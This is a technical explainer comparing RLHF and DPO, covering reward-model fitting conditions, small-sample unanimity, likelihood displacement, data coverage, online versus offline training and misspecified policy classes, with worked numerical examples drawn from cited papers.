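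This would be harmless if the policy could produce c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy splits almost all its probability between a and b, and almost never produces c. A KL limit of log 2, or about 0.69, lets the policy move nearly all its probability to either a or b. Making c common would require a far larger divergence, so the choice is effectively between a and b. RLHF moves the probability to b, while maximizing average utility within the same limit would move it to a.

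The ratio between the two average utilities is about e^κ / (10κ) in this construction, which is about 3 at κ = 5 and 220 at κ = 10. Without a KL constraint, the distortion at κ = 10 is at most 25. However, a larger κ also requires more imbalanced data, and c must make up more than 99.9% of the draws at κ = 10. Clones can also create such an imbalance, and in their full proof Gölz and colleagues draw responses uniformly but include a very large number of copies of c.

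Nash learning from human feedback keeps its distortion bound of ρ for every pair distribution and every reference policy. It uses each pair's win rate separately, so with enough data, frequently compared pairs can't skew the results for rarely compared ones.

A developer who uses RLHF or DPO could instead draw both responses from the reference policy. In this example, annotators would then mostly compare a with b, and a would get the higher reward. The reference policy is therefore a sensible default source of responses, but no one has shown that using it always keeps the distortion low. Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion can still be as large as their lower bound for the Borda count.

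## What happens with few or unanimous comparisons

RLHF and DPO can share an optimum only if one exists. Some sets of labels have no best-fitting reward, and small samples often have this problem even when annotators disagree. Training with either method then widens a reward gap without limit, so the final policy depends on when the developer stops training and on any penalties in the loss.

### Ford's condition

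In 1957, Ford found the exact condition for the Bradley-Terry fit to be finite and unique up to a constant. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) states the condition: however we split the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, we must be able to get from any response to any other by following the arrows.

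The condition can fail in two ways. If annotators never compared the two groups, the reward gap between them can take any value without changing the loss. If one group won every comparison, a wider gap always lowers the loss.

A single one-sided pair does not stop the fitted rewards from being finite if other comparisons lead from the losing response back to the winning one. In the earlier election, B beat C every time, but C sometimes beat A and A sometimes beat B. The arrows therefore led from C back to B through A, and the fitted rewards were finite.

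With only two responses and unanimous labels, no finite reward gap minimizes the loss. The average loss at a gap of g is log(1 + e^(−g)), which is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes the same problem in terms of probabilities, where the estimate reaches 0 or 1.

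In DPO, the log-odds of the preferred response grow without bound as the implicit reward gap does, and a large β only slows this growth. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and β = 10, the preferred response has a probability of 62% at a gap of 5 and 99.3% at a gap of 50.

### Small samples hide disagreement

If annotators follow Bradley-Terry models, the optimum is always finite with unlimited data on every pair. But when a pair has only a few labels, they may all go to the same response. The table gives the probability that this happens for a single pair.

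| Number of labels | Annotators split 60:40 | Annotators split 80:20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 52% |
| 5 | 9% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 11% |

The reward gap that fits a 60:40 split is 0.41. With only three labels drawn from that split, the fitted gap is 0.69 in the right direction in 43% of samples, 0.69 in the wrong direction in 29%, and infinite in the remaining 28%, where all three labels agree.

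*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that developers can check Ford's condition only after they have the comparison results. Predicting whether it will hold requires assumptions about the rewards and about which pairs annotators see. An earlier result, for the case where every pair is compared, required enough comparisons and a small range of scores.

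### One label for each pair

Consider a dataset with one pair per prompt and one label per pair. The reward-model loss is then

Σ log(1 + e^(−g_i)), summed over the records,

where g_i is the gap between the winner and the loser in record i. Each gap appears in only one term. A model without any limits would widen all of them, each in the direction of its own label. Two annotators who disagree never affect the same term, so there is nothing to combine into a Borda count. Any aggregation has to come from generalization, because a real model treats similar prompts and responses alike.

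Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derive how this works for a model that answers with a single token and whose prompt embeddings stay fixed. Let r_i be the implicit reward gap for record i. Training changes r_j at a rate proportional to

Σ σ(−r_i) · a_ij · s_ij, summed over the records i.

The first factor is large for records that the model still predicts badly. The second, a_ij, is 2 if both records prefer the same token over the same alternative, and −2 if they rank those two tokens in opposite orders. The third, s_ij, is the inner product of the two prompts' embeddings.

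Suppose ten annotators each judge one of ten similar yes-or-no prompts, and six prefer "yes." If the embeddings are identical, all ten prompts share one gap, and training settles at a predicted share of 60% for "yes." If the embeddings have inner products of zero, the model fits each prompt's label separately. Between these extremes, the result depends on how long training lasts. For example, suppose each prompt's inner product with any other prompt is 0.8 of its inner product with itself. At first, the model roughly follows the majority and shifts towards "yes" on all ten prompts, though the four whose annotators chose "no" move only 78% as fast as the rest. But the embeddings differ enough for the model to memorize every label, so with enough training those four prompts turn to "no."

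Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions, DPO reaches a positive gap on every training record after finitely many steps and then predicts new preferences correctly with high probability. The conditions involve how many concepts, such as personality traits, the data contains and how similar the responses are in structure. These guarantees suit labels that apply a concept consistently. When labels on near-identical prompts conflict, a positive gap on every record means the model has memorized the conflicting labels.

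### Does an underfitted reward model protect RLHF?

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that proposed IPO, that DPO's KL penalty stops restraining the policy when labels are unanimous. In their example, 80% of people prefer y to y′, but the few labels collected all favor y. DPO's optimum then gives y′ zero probability, whatever the value of β. They expect RLHF to be more robust in practice because developers regularize their reward models, which keeps the fitted rewards finite, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves.

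The first part of the argument is right, but the second can't describe a difference between the two optima, because an unregularized reward model has no finite optimum on these labels either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever the reward-model loss has a minimum.

The two methods also agree if both stop at the same reward gap. Suppose the developer stops training the reward model when its gap on a unanimous pair is 3. With an even reference policy, RLHF's optimum then gives the preferred response a probability of 95% at λ = 1 and 57% at λ = 10. DPO with β = λ, stopped at an implicit reward gap of 3, gives the same two policies. However, early stopping in RLHF limits the reward model, and the second stage still applies the full KL penalty, whereas early stopping in DPO limits the policy itself. One pass over the data need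 not produce the same gap in both methods.

Even with finite rewards, the optimal policy can move far from the reference policy. At λ = 0.1, a reward gap of 3 between two responses multiplies the reference odds in favor of the higher-reward one by e^30, or about 10 trillion.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO against IPO on small synthetic problems. In one, the data contained three responses and one label for each pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO converged to always choosing A for every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when β was large. These experiments confirm the problem with DPO but don't include RLHF. Their claim about underfitted reward models in practice is plausible, but they don't test it.

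### Matching the penalties

A developer who wants DPO to reach the same optimum as a reward model with the quadratic penalty of Siththaranjan and colleagues, (c/2) · Σ r(y)², has to translate that penalty. Write ℓ(y) for log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) and ℓ̄ for its unweighted average over the responses. The matching penalty is

(cβ²/2) · Σ (ℓ(y) − ℓ̄)².

The factor β² appears because the implicit reward is βℓ. We subtract the average because the penalized rewards average zero, but the implicit rewards don't necessarily.

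For two responses with unanimous labels and c = 0.1, the penalized reward gap is 2.13. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and β = λ = 1, both methods give the preferred response a probability of 89%. The factor β² matters a great deal when β is small. With β = 0.1, a developer who leaves it out penalizes DPO 100 times as strongly as intended, and the preferred response gets a probability of only 72%. With the correct factor, it gets nearly 100%, as it would under RLHF with λ = 0.1.

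In practice, the penalty would cover only sampled responses. Penalties on network weights are harder still to match, since the same change in weights affects a reward model and a policy differently.

### Losses with a finite target

IPO changes the loss instead. Let h be the increase in the log-odds of the winner against the loser, relative to the reference policy. For each record, IPO minimizes

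(h − 1/(2β))²,

so with two responses, unanimous labels and an even reference policy, the preferred response ends up at 62% for β = 1 and 51% for β = 10.

IPO's target is the same for one label as for a million unanimous ones. If annotators split 60:40, IPO with β = 1 and unlimited data would give the preferred response 52%, but with only three labels, all favoring that response, it would give 62%. IPO limits the damage from a misleading sample but does not adjust for the sample's size. A quadratic penalty does adjust for size if the developer adds it to the total loss rather than the average. With c = 1 and β = 1, the favored response gets 66% after one label, 78% after three matching labels, and 98% after 100.

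*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a reward model again. Distillation generally means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. If a policy's implicit reward gaps must match those of a fitted reward model, their targets are finite as long as the fitted rewards are. The policy then inherits any errors in the reward model, but also its underfitting, which is the protection that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues thought DPO had lost.

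### Responses that annotators never compared

The other way to violate Ford's condition is to leave some responses out of the data. Suppose annotators compare only A and B and split 60:40, while the policy can also produce C. The reference policy gives each response one third, and β = 1. The DPO loss depends only on the odds of A against B, so these two policies fit equally well:

| A | B | C | Average DPO loss |
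|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.673 |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.673 |

In the second policy, A and B have both lost most of their probability to a response that nobody judged. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, where any policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses is optimal.

RLHF lacks the same information. A reward model that puts C 0.18 below A has the same loss as one that puts C 2.71 above A, and with λ = 1 they lead to the two policies in the table. A quadratic penalty on the rewards of all three responses would remove this ambiguity by giving C the average reward.

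In practice, what happens to C depends on the architecture and the course of training. If the policy is a table with a separate adjustable score for each response, DPO never updates C's score, and training ends close to the first row. This casts doubt on another experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who report that DPO ignores the reference policy for a response missing from the data. The dataset they print has one label each way between two responses and none for the third, so in their setup the third should keep roughly its reference probability. Their result would make sense if the third response had lost at least one comparison, and their discussion describes a response that never wins.

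Reward models often misjudge responses outside their training data, and when they overrate poor ones, the policy can learn to produce them. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They train the reward model further to give low scores to the responses a policy finds by drawing several and keeping the one with the highest reward, while still fitting the recorded preferences. On a summarization dataset, the further training raised the selected responses' win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

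Xu and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO on the pessimistic reward and no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data but generally matched or outperformed DPO and two of its variants. This result complicates the argument that RLHF is safe because its reward model is underfitted. An ordinary reward model can assign finite but wrong rewards to responses absent from its training data, and in this experiment a targeted correction to the reward worked without keeping the policy close to the reference.

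### When both responses become less probable

Training a neural network on two responses also changes the probabilities of other responses, sometimes with severe effects. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers the loss while making the preferred responses less probable. This can happen because the DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the two log-probabilities grows, even if both fall and the rejected response falls faster.

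In one experiment, three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never," the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. In other cases the probability shifted to harmless variants, such as the same word capitalized differently.

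A language model scores each next token by the inner product of the token's vector with a hidden state that summarizes the text so far. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the vectors are similar, their common part cancels, and what is left may favor a quite different token. To illustrate, suppose the vectors have a single coordinate, with a value of 1 for "Yes," −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never." The difference between "No" and "Never" is then 1, which points towards "Yes":

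| Steps of size 1 | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.87 |

Each step multiplies the odds of "No" against "Never" by e, so the DPO loss falls throughout.

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in safety training. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labeled refusals as better. Llama already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. DPO training on the pairs reduced its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the judge favored only refusals. For Google's Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

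The best remedy was to remove pairs with similar responses. The similarity score is the dot product of the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for response length, raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term for imitating the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less. In the single-token experiments, the preferred token lost probability under IPO too. IPO's finite target for the gap between the two responses doesn't stop both from losing probability. These experiments compared direct methods, so they don't establish whether RLHF would have kept the model refusing.

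### Error bounds for finite data

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, bound how far DPO's loss can be above the lowest loss that any predictor of pairwise choices could reach. They keep the fit finite by clipping every implicit reward to lie between −B and B. The bound then has three parts:

- The first depends on how well a network of the given size can approximate the best rewards, and shrinks as the network grows.
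- The second is based on the earlier measure of misfit, the squared sum of log-odds around a loop of three responses. Neither more data nor a larger network reduces it. For the earlier voting cycle, with independent uniform draws, it is 0.040, and the actual extra loss is 0.038.
- The third is the sampling error. It includes a term for the network's capacity to fit random labels, plus 2 log(1 + e^(2B)) · √(log(2/α) / (2n)) for n labels and a confidence of 1 − α.

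With B = 5, 60,000 labels and 95% confidence, the last expression is 0.11, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing. Wills and colleagues double the bound on the loss and take the square root to get a bound on accuracy. This gives 0.47, so on that term alone the guarantee allows accuracy to be 47 percentage points below the best possible. Getting this down to 5 points would take about 470 million labels. The bound helps separate the sources of error, but a developer can't use it to work out how many labels are enough. The theorem also excludes preferences on which the whole population is unanimous.

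This accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the policy has raised the odds of the annotator's preferred response over the other response, relative to the reference policy. As Wills and colleagues acknowledge, both responses can still become less probable. In the example with "No" and "Never," if most annotators prefer "No," the policy that answers "Yes" 87% of the time has the highest possible accuracy on that pair.

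## Fixed data against fresh samples from the policy

DPO trains only on the stored pairs that annotators compared. In RLHF's second stage, the policy generates new responses, and the developer measures the pooled reward r̂ and the KL divergence on them. Researchers call training on the policy's current responses online or on-policy, and training on a stored dataset offline.

Sampling new responses from the policy makes no difference at the exact, unrestricted optimum. That optimum depends only on r̂, π_ref and λ, and the new responses add no information about people because the r̂ that scores them was fitted only to the old labels. If the stored pairs determine every reward gap, DPO reaches the same policy without generating any responses.

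The methods can produce different policies when the stored pairs leave some responses out. Both must then extrapolate from the responses that annotators compared, RLHF with its reward model and DPO with the policy itself. RLHF also samples responses from the current policy and uses them to measure how far it has moved from the reference policy. If a response's probability rises from one in a million under the reference policy to 63% under the current one, the logarithm of the ratio is 13.4, so with λ = 0.1 the KL penalty subtracts 1.34 from the reward each time that response is sampled. The DPO loss doesn't penalize this increase directly, because the response appears in none of the pairs.

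Extrapolation can also go well. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with responses that share features. In an adapted version, two numbers describe each response: (1, 0) for y1, (½, ½) for y2 and (0, 1) for y3. The rewards and the policy's log-probabilities are both weighted sums of these numbers, up to a constant. If annotators compare only y1 and y2, and the fitted gap is 1 in favor of y2, then y3's reward must be 1 higher than y2's. With an even reference policy and β = λ = 1, both methods lower y1 from 33% to 9% and y2 from 33% to 24%, and raise y3, which nobody has judged, to 67%. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues left the best response out of the data, and both DPO and online reinforcement learning still made it more probable.

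### Global and local coverage

Whether extrapolation can go badly wrong depends on coverage, meaning how well the data include the responses that the trained policy may produce. Song and colleagues assume that the responses in the data come from π_ref and measure coverage by the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). They distinguish two conditions:

- Global coverage limits the ratio for every possible policy. Since some policy always gives the rarest response, the limit can't be lower than 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. With 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, it is at least 10^470.
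- Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

The ratio matters because the data ensure that r̂ is accurate only on responses that π_ref tends to give. A policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most the average error in the learned reward gap between a response from the best policy and one from the trained policy. If the trained policy gives some response C times as often as π_ref did, an error on that response can count C times as much. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall is at most a constant times C√ε, where C is the global limit and ε is the mean squared error of the learned rewards on responses from π_ref. For RLHF the same bound holds with the local limit, which is never larger and can be far smaller.

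RLHF can use the local limit because its optimum has a bounded KL divergence from the reference policy whenever the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R. The optimum scores at least as well on the regularized objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. The optimum's penalty, which is λ times its KL divergence, therefore can't exceed its gain in reward over the reference policy. That gain is at most 2R, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/λ.

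### A response that the reference policy never gives

DPO has no such bound. Suppose there are three responses, and the reference policy gives only y1 and y2. Another policy multiplies the optimal policy's probabilities of y1 and y2 by exp(−e/β), for a small positive number e, and gives the remaining probability to y3. As in the earlier example with a response that nobody judged, the DPO loss stays at its minimum, and each implicit reward on the covered responses is wrong by only e. But with e = β = 0.1, the policy gives y3 63% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so its score on the regularized objective is minus infinity. RLHF's optimum never gives y3, whatever finite reward y3 has.

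*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an earlier version of this construction. In it, a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, while PPO's policy has probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. Song and colleagues object that such earlier constructions needed unanimous preferences and allowed arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. Their own construction works with bounded true rewards and a learned reward that has only a small error on everything the data cover.

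A real language model gives y3 a very small probability instead of zero, and then RLHF's protection depends on λ. Suppose the reference probability of y3 is one in a million, the reward model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, and it wrongly gives y3 the maximum and the other two the minimum:

| λ | Upper bound on KL divergence | Probability of y3 under RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.2% |
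| 0.1 | 20 | 99.8% |

At λ = 0.1, RLHF almost always gives the overrated response, even though its KL divergence is within the bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a bounded KL divergence can still make a response exponentially more probable than the reference policy did, so they have to assume that the local limit is reasonably small.

The separation also depends on assuming that rewards lie between −R and R, an assumption made only for RLHF. If DPO's implicit rewards had the same bounds, its KL divergence would be at most R/β, and the construction would fail. Song and colleagues defend the different treatment as practical, because developers routinely clip or normalize a reward model's output, whereas no natural restriction on a policy keeps its log-ratios bounded on every response. They also prove that DPO has RLHF's guarantee if the developer considers only policies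 within the same KL limit. DPO by itself lacks this control over the KL divergence, but a developer can add it without a reward model.

### DPO with a KL penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which minimizes the DPO loss on stored preference pairs plus a KL penalty estimated from the policy's current responses. These responses are not labeled or scored.

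They compared DPO and HyPO on a dataset of Reddit post summaries, starting from the same fine-tuned models and training on the same preference data for one pass. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries per model, and the results are averages over three random seeds:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
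| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO while staying closer to the reference policy. Both methods used the same learning rate, batch size and β = 0.05. This isolates the effect of HyPO's added penalty, but DPO might have done better with a larger β. Training took one to two hours with DPO and four to five with HyPO, which had to generate text.

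On a chat task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO. HyPO also penalized long responses in this experiment, so the KL penalty may not be the reason for the gain. In summarization, HyPO remained below the win rate published for PPO. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage doesn't explain everything, and suggest that the learned reward may generalize better.

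### The loss and the stored responses

If fresh samples are too expensive, the developer can still choose the loss and the data. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) analyze DPO, IPO and many variants without using the substitution that turns a reward into a policy, so their results don't require a method to have an RLHF counterpart. They find that the quality of the learned policy depends on coverage, the loss function, and whether the loss divides the policy's probabilities by those of a baseline policy, as DPO does with π_ref. They also test some of the theory in a small summarization experiment.

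The loss function matters partly because the same excess loss can allow errors of very different sizes. With DPO's logistic loss, an average loss 0.001 above the minimum allows an error of about 0.09 in a reward gap whose true value is 0, but of more than 0.5 in one whose true value is 5. With IPO's squared loss, the same excess allows an error of about 0.03 in the log-odds, wherever the target lies. The reward model in RLHF has the same logistic loss as DPO, so r̂ can also have larger errors for strong preferences.

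*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds in a simplified model that when high-quality responses are frequent in the data, DPO's gradient is stronger and it learns faster. The quality of stored responses can therefore affect how quickly DPO learns, even when its optimum is the same.

### Experiments with online and offline training

To measure the effect of fresh samples alone, an experiment has to use the same labels and starting model for both methods and tune them equally. Few comparisons do all of this.

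A Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), found a clear advantage for online methods and tested possible explanations one by one. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at picking the preferred response from a pair, but worse at generating good responses. This fits the difference between the losses, since DPO trains the policy on pairs and RLHF trains it on responses it generates itself. The results also count against treating Song and colleagues' theorem as a full explanation, though they present it only as one explanation.

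The size of the gap also seems to depend on the data. According to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Ivison and colleagues found that better preference data improved performance by 8%, while using PPO instead of DPO improved it by 2.5%. The review recommends PPO when the data have limited coverage and the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost.

Even experiments that start both methods from the same model can train them on different preference labels. *TaP* (2025) ran PPO and DPO from the same twelve checkpoints, but split each preference dataset in half, training the reward models on one half and the policies on the other. DPO and PPO's reward model therefore learned from different human or model preferences. For one policy with 3 billion parameters, the reward model started from a model with 14 billion. If PPO did better there, the larger reward model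 could be the reason.

Another way to separate sampling from the loss is to let every method use fresh responses. Calandriello and colleagues did this for news summaries with a policy of 770 million parameters. They trained a reward model for reinforcement learning and a preference model for the other methods, both with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons. A preference model takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Google's PaLM 2 then judged the results:

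- Online DPO's summaries beat those from reinforcement learning 73% of the time.
- Online IPO's summaries beat those from online DPO 61% of the time.

This suggests that DPO's loss doesn't hurt its performance once it trains on fresh responses. But the tuning favored the direct methods. For reinforcement learning, the researchers tried six KL coefficients and compared the policies after 10,000 steps. For online DPO and IPO, they tried five coefficients, trained for up to 30,000 steps, and kept the checkpoint that did best against the chosen reinforcement learning policy.

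*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reported that on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and improved steadily, while existing methods could get worse with more iterations. On-policy DPO needs preferences between the new responses, which give it information that the stored pairs lack. The paper also proves that DPO converges in two rounds, regardless of the reference policy's coverage, when combined with a sampling scheme that the developer can compute before training.

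### Online and exploratory DPO

Online DPO alternates between collecting data and training. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol in which the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a person or a model picks the better one, and the labeled pair joins the dataset. DPO then trains a new policy on all the pairs collected so far. A common variant runs only a few rounds and collects a large batch of pairs in each.

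Fresh samples from the policy don't help if they never include the best response. Xie and colleagues prove this for a case with two responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy that makes the better response so rare that online DPO probably won't sample it for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. During those rounds, the policy stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the regularized objective. A small β makes this worse because the optimum then strongly favors the better response, even if the reference policy hardly ever produces it. According to Xie and colleagues, RLHF with PPO fails in the same way because it also samples only from the current policy.

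Their alternative, XPO, makes two changes:

1. It draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. If both came from a policy that almost always gives the same answer, most comparisons would be between identical responses.
2. It adds α · Σ log π(ỹ) to the DPO loss, summed over the responses ỹ drawn from the reference policy, with α > 0. Minimizing this term lowers the probability of typical reference responses and moves it to others, which the policy then tries.

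The DPO part of the loss limits this effect because it penalizes policies that contradict the labels. If an untried response turns out to be bad, training on the next labels lowers its probability again.

XPO's shortfall after T rounds is proportional to √(C/T), apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. C measures coverage under the best possible data distribution instead of under π_ref. For two responses, C is at most 2, so XPO avoids the exponential wait in the example. The proof assumes that all preferences follow one Bradley-Terry reward. It also requires finding the exact minimum of a loss that is generally not convex, which no one can guarantee for a large network.

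Xie and colleagues compared XPO with online DPO using the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, prompts, preference model and number of response pairs. Over three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.1% to 27.3% with online DPO and to 29.4% with XPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it rose from 9.4% to 24.9% with online DPO and to 27.2% with XPO. These gaps of about two points are too small to show an advantage, since the researchers warn that win rates can vary by three to four points between random seeds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy was 73.5% before training and, after the third round, 72.9% with online DPO and 76.0% with XPO.

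### When people label the new responses

When training uses the old reward r̂ to score fresh responses from the policy, the aggregate stays the same. If the responses in the original data were drawn independently, r̂ ranks responses by their Borda count against the opponents in those data, however many new responses the policy generates. If people compare the new responses instead, the policy supplies the opponents, so the Borda count changes as the policy changes.

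The earlier example with two equally common types of annotator shows how. In the pooled records, y2 narrowly beats y1, but y1 beats y3 more often than y2 does. Suppose people label an unlimited number of pairs in each round, with both responses drawn from the current policy. DPO then fits a new policy to that round's labels alone. Every round uses β = 0.05 and the same even reference policy, which also supplies the pairs for the first round.

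| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After round 1 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 53% | 0.3% |
| After round 3 | 46% | 53% | 1% |

In round 1, y3 makes up a third of the opponents, which is enough to put y1 ahead. Training almost eliminates y3, so in round 2 y1 and y2 mostly face each other, and y2 takes the lead. The probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 settle at about 47%, 52% and 1%, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed. RLHF with λ = 0.05 and the reward from round 1 would stay at 79%, 20% and 1%, however many new responses it scored.

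The new labels here favor y2, the response with the highest average reward, but only by coincidence, because the comparisons still don't record how strongly people feel. If the developer keeps the labels from earlier rounds, as is normal in online DPO, the opponents come from a mixture of all the policies so far, and y3 loses its influence more slowly.

A model can also label the fresh pairs. If it draws its labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities based on r̂, then r̂ fits every pair exactly, and training recovers r̂ whatever the opponents are. A preference model, such as the one in Calandriello and colleagues' experiments, can represent a separate win rate for each pair, including rates that no single reward fits. A perfectly accurate one would produce the same table of win rates as the human annotators. The opponents can therefore change without new human labels, though for new kinds of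 response the win rates are only the model's predictions.

Calandriello and colleagues work out where this process leads for IPO. With stored data, IPO's optimum depends on Borda scores against a fixed distribution of opponents. In the online version, the policy must satisfy

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

where P(y ≻ π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π itself. The policy now appears on both sides. A policy that satisfies this condition is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which each wants to win comparisons and pays a KL penalty. Neither policy can improve its result by changing alone. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that online IPO's average update points in the same direction as self-play, in which a policy trains to beat a copy of itself. Online IPO thus replaces the developer's choice of opponents with the policy's own responses,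 though π_ref and β still affect which responses those are.

Online DPO generally doesn't reach the same equilibrium as online IPO. If one Bradley-Terry reward explains all the preferences, RLHF's optimum is also a stationary point of online DPO, meaning further training from there leaves the policy unchanged on average. With two responses, an even reference policy, β = 1 and an 80:20 split among annotators, online DPO gives the preferred response 80% of the time and online IPO gives it 57%. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses the methods agree only when annotators split evenly.

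## When the model cannot represent the fitted reward

If the network can't represent the optimal policy for the pooled reward r̂, RLHF and DPO can reach different policies even with unlimited data and exact optimization. The two methods use different criteria to select a substitute from the policies the network can represent.

### Two kinds of misspecification

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. The Bradley-Terry model can be misspecified in preference training, because the pooled choices of annotators who disagree may not fit any single reward. DPO and reward-model RLHF then fit the same compromise reward r̂, so they make the same error.

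Preference training can also be misspecified about policies. A network with billions of parameters still can't set the probability of each of 10^470 possible responses independently. The policies that it can represent form its policy class, and the optimal policy for r̂ may lie outside this class. The proof that the two losses share a minimizer assumed that it doesn't. If it does, the methods part:

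- DPO picks the policy in the class whose implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), best predicts the labels on the compared pairs.
- RLHF fits r̂ with a separate model, then picks the policy in the class with the highest KL-regularized objective for r̂.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose three responses, y1, y2 and y3, have rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and all annotators choose between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from these rewards. The reference policy is uniform and β = λ = 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θφ), where φ is 0 for y1, 1 for y2 and 2 for y3. The most probable response is y3 when θ is positive and y1 when θ is negative, so no value of θ makes y2, the best response, the most probable.

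Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are 0, θ and 2θ. To find DPO's optimum, we set the slope of its loss in θ to zero. Each pair contributes its share of the comparisons, times its difference in φ, times the error in the predicted choice probability. If μ12 is the share of comparisons between y1 and y2, and so on, the condition is

μ12 · (σ(θ) − σ(2)) + μ23 · (σ(θ) − σ(−1)) + 2μ13 · (σ(2θ) − σ(1)) = 0.

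When all pairs are equally common, this simplifies to σ(θ) + σ(2θ) = 1.306, and θ is about 0.43.

RLHF maximizes expected reward minus the KL divergence. Raising θ slightly changes the probability of each response in proportion to π(y) · (φ(y) − φ̄), where φ̄ is the average of φ under the policy. The slope of the objective is therefore

Σ π(y) · (φ(y) − φ̄) · (r̂(y) − θφ(y)) = Cov(φ, r̂) − θ · Var(φ),

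and the optimum satisfies θ = Cov(φ, r̂) / Var(φ). This is the slope of the best straight line through the rewards when each response counts according to its probability under the policy itself. At the solution the covariance is 0.210 and the variance 0.631, so θ is about 0.33.

| | θ | y1 | y2 | y3 | Expected reward | Regularized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
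| DPO | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 1.051 |
| RLHF | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 1.055 |
| Optimum without restriction | – | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.58 | 1.309 |

The loss each method suffers from the restricted policy class is far larger than the difference between the two methods. Neither policy follows the Borda count, which puts y2 first. In RLHF, r̂ still ranks the responses by Borda count, but the policy can't reproduce that ranking. The proof that DPO follows the Borda count needed a separate zero-slope condition for each response, but a policy with one parameter satisfies only one condition in total.

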